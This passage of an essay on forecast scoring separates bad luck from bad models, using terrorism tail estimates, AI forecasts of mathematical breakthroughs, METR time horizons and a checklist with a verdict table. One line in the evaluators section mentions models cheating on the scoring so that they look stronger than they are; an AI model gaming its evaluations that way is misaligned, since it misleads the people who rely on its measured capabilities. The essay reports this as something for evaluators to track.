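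None of these probabilities is below 1%, the threshold Clauset and Woodard set for an outlier, so they concluded that the attacks were not one. Likelihood-ratio tests could not separate the power law from the log-normal (p = 0.78) or the stretched exponential (p = 0.44), but the conclusion did not depend on choosing between them. They also checked that the method could detect a real outlier by adding an event with a true probability of 0.1% to artificial data. With a few hundred observations, the method estimated the event's probability correctly.

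The answer depends on the comparison group. For attacks in developed countries, the estimate was 3% when the researchers fitted the tail to the whole record and 23% when they used only events with at least ten deaths. One published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), accepted the main result but stressed the wide intervals. It added that the attacks look more like an outlier among attacks with unconventional weapons, where the estimate was 6%. White (2013), in a reply with the same title, doubted that long historical trends alone are useful for predicting rare events. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that discussants also questioned the assumption that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

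The assumption that the underlying process stays the same matters most for AI. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years after the list appeared in 2000. At that rate, the chance of two or more solutions in one year would be about 1 in 1,300, but AI produced solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis within three months. This is an outlier by Clauset and Woodard's standard, and the obvious reason is that the process producing proofs had changed. A forecaster who relied on the old rate had a bad model, even if the rate accurately summarized the past.

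### What the forecaster could have known

Ignoring available evidence is a mistake even when the forecast turns out well. To check for it, a scorer needs to know when the forecast was made and what was public at the time. AI Digest's 2025 survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that forecasts made before and after the announcement can therefore be compared. A low forecast may have been reasonable in early December, but the same forecast in January would need an explanation.

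The size of a forecast's revisions can help tell bad luck from a bad model. If a forecaster starts at probability p and uses every piece of news correctly until the question is settled, the squared changes in the forecast add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a starting forecast of 5%, that is 0.0475. The market on P versus NP moved from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, which alone contributes at least 0.2, over four times the average for the question's whole life. We cannot tell from one question whether the 5% was too low or the news was exceptional. If the same thing happened on many questions, the starting forecasts would be too confident or the later ones too volatile.

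By this standard, some AI forecasts were mistakes regardless of the outcome:

- Many Metaculus users had not updated their Riemann forecasts, so the published 2035 partly reflected old evidence.
- Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and ignored what the question itself suggested.
- The median expert on the LEAP panel expected time horizons to grow more slowly than any trend METR had measured. A forecaster could defend this with a reason to expect a slowdown, but the trend data alone did not support it.

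Cotra, by contrast, publicly corrected her January forecasts ten months before they were due to be settled. The forecasts may still have been wrong, but she did not ignore the new evidence.

A model can also be right in some parts and wrong in others, so rejecting all of it over one bad forecast can discard parts that work. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, from the early 2020s, forecast human-level AI from trends in computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report correctly predicted that scaling up would work and that AI would boom, but its headline date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

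### Misses by evaluators

Evaluators have an advantage over forecasters because they can often repeat the test, for example by running an old model again on new tasks. Forecasters can't rerun 2025 to see whether AI progress was unusually fast.

The binomial calculation that set the bound can also check whether a surprise could be due to running too few trials. Suppose a model passed 3,000 trials without a failure and then failed once in every 2,000 uses. At that rate, it had a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so luck is a reasonable explanation. If it failed once in every 300 uses, the chance was about 1 in 22,000. It is then more likely that the trials were unlike real use or that many of them repeated the same prompt.

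When a test suite has too few hard tasks, repeating the same tasks does not help, because the missing information is about harder tasks that the suite lacks. An evaluator who publishes only the central figure makes a forecasting error, but one who publishes a wide upper range, or warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable as METR did, does not. Running earlier models on a harder suite shows whether their old scores were too low. If nearly all of the scores rise, the old suite was biased toward low scores.

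Poor setup usually makes a model look weaker than it is. When users find better prompts and tools, evaluators can retest the old model with them. If its score rises a lot, they should check whether the better setup was available at the time of the original test. If it was, the original result was an error. If not, evaluators can still use the size of the rise to judge how much margin to add next time. Cheating on the scoring makes a model look stronger than it is, so evaluators should track it separately. Otherwise the two errors could cancel, like those of the forecaster described by Allen and colleagues.

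If the test measured the wrong thing, bad luck is not a plausible explanation for a missed forecast, because running more trials would not close the gap. It is more useful to compare the test with a second measurement recorded beforehand, such as OpenAI's figures for tasks its own researchers delegated. The gap between those figures and METR's time horizons is evidence against forecasts of unsupervised work based on the horizons, but not against METR's measurements.

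### A procedure and its verdicts

The tests work best in an order that deals with selection and ignored evidence before any calculation:

1. Establish whether anyone chose the question before knowing the result. If not, count the questions it could have come from and correct for them.
2. List what was public when the forecaster made or last confirmed the forecast. If the forecast ignored important evidence, class it as an error, whatever happened.
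3. Group questions that one cause could have moved together. Combine p-values within a group by a rule that allows for dependence, and use Fisher's method only across groups.
4. Check the direction and size of the misses in each group, and look for the same lean in a later batch.
5. Compare the forecast with rivals already on record, and hindcast the method if past data exist.

A miss counts as luck if the result was reasonably likely under the forecast and no other test shows an error. It counts as a model error if the forecaster ignored evidence or repeated the same miss after they could have corrected it. Misses that fit neither description remain unsettled.

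| Miss | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue, 2025 and 2026 | Model error | Too low twice, the second time after the first miss was becoming clear |
| LEAP experts' eight-hour horizon by 2030 | Model error, unless they had evidence of a slowdown | Slower than every measured trend |
| Stale Metaculus dates for Riemann, and Claude's 0.05% | Model error | Ignored available evidence |
| Millennium problems at their historical rate | Model error | Two solutions in one year had a chance of about 1 in 1,300 |
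| Benchmark scores for 2025 | Luck | Misses on both sides, two forecasts almost exact |
| Experts' AI forecasts in the tournament | Luck | Combined p-value of 0.13 even if independent |
| Superforecasters' AI forecasts in the tournament | Unsettled | 0.008 to 0.2, depending on dependence |
| Cotra's January time horizon | Unsettled | METR changed its task suite |
| Riemann forecasts that people had kept current | Unsettled | One event, and no record of what those people gave it |
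| The pace of *AI 2027* | Unsettled | One detailed scenario has no range to test |

The verdict on revenue would be weaker if the 2026 forecasters had adjusted for the previous miss and then faced another exceptional year. Todd's much higher forecast for the whole industry is a sign that at least one forecaster did adjust.

The tournament's questions due in 2030 will provide only limited evidence on whether the superforecasters were unlucky or had a bad model. They made those forecasts in 2022 too, and the progress they failed to predict by 2025 will also affect the 2030 results, so a second set of misses would partly repeat the first. New forecasts by the same people would be a better test. If AI results again came in 1.4 standard deviations above their medians, the combined result of the two batches would have had about a 2% chance with sound forecasts, even counting each batch as a single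 question.
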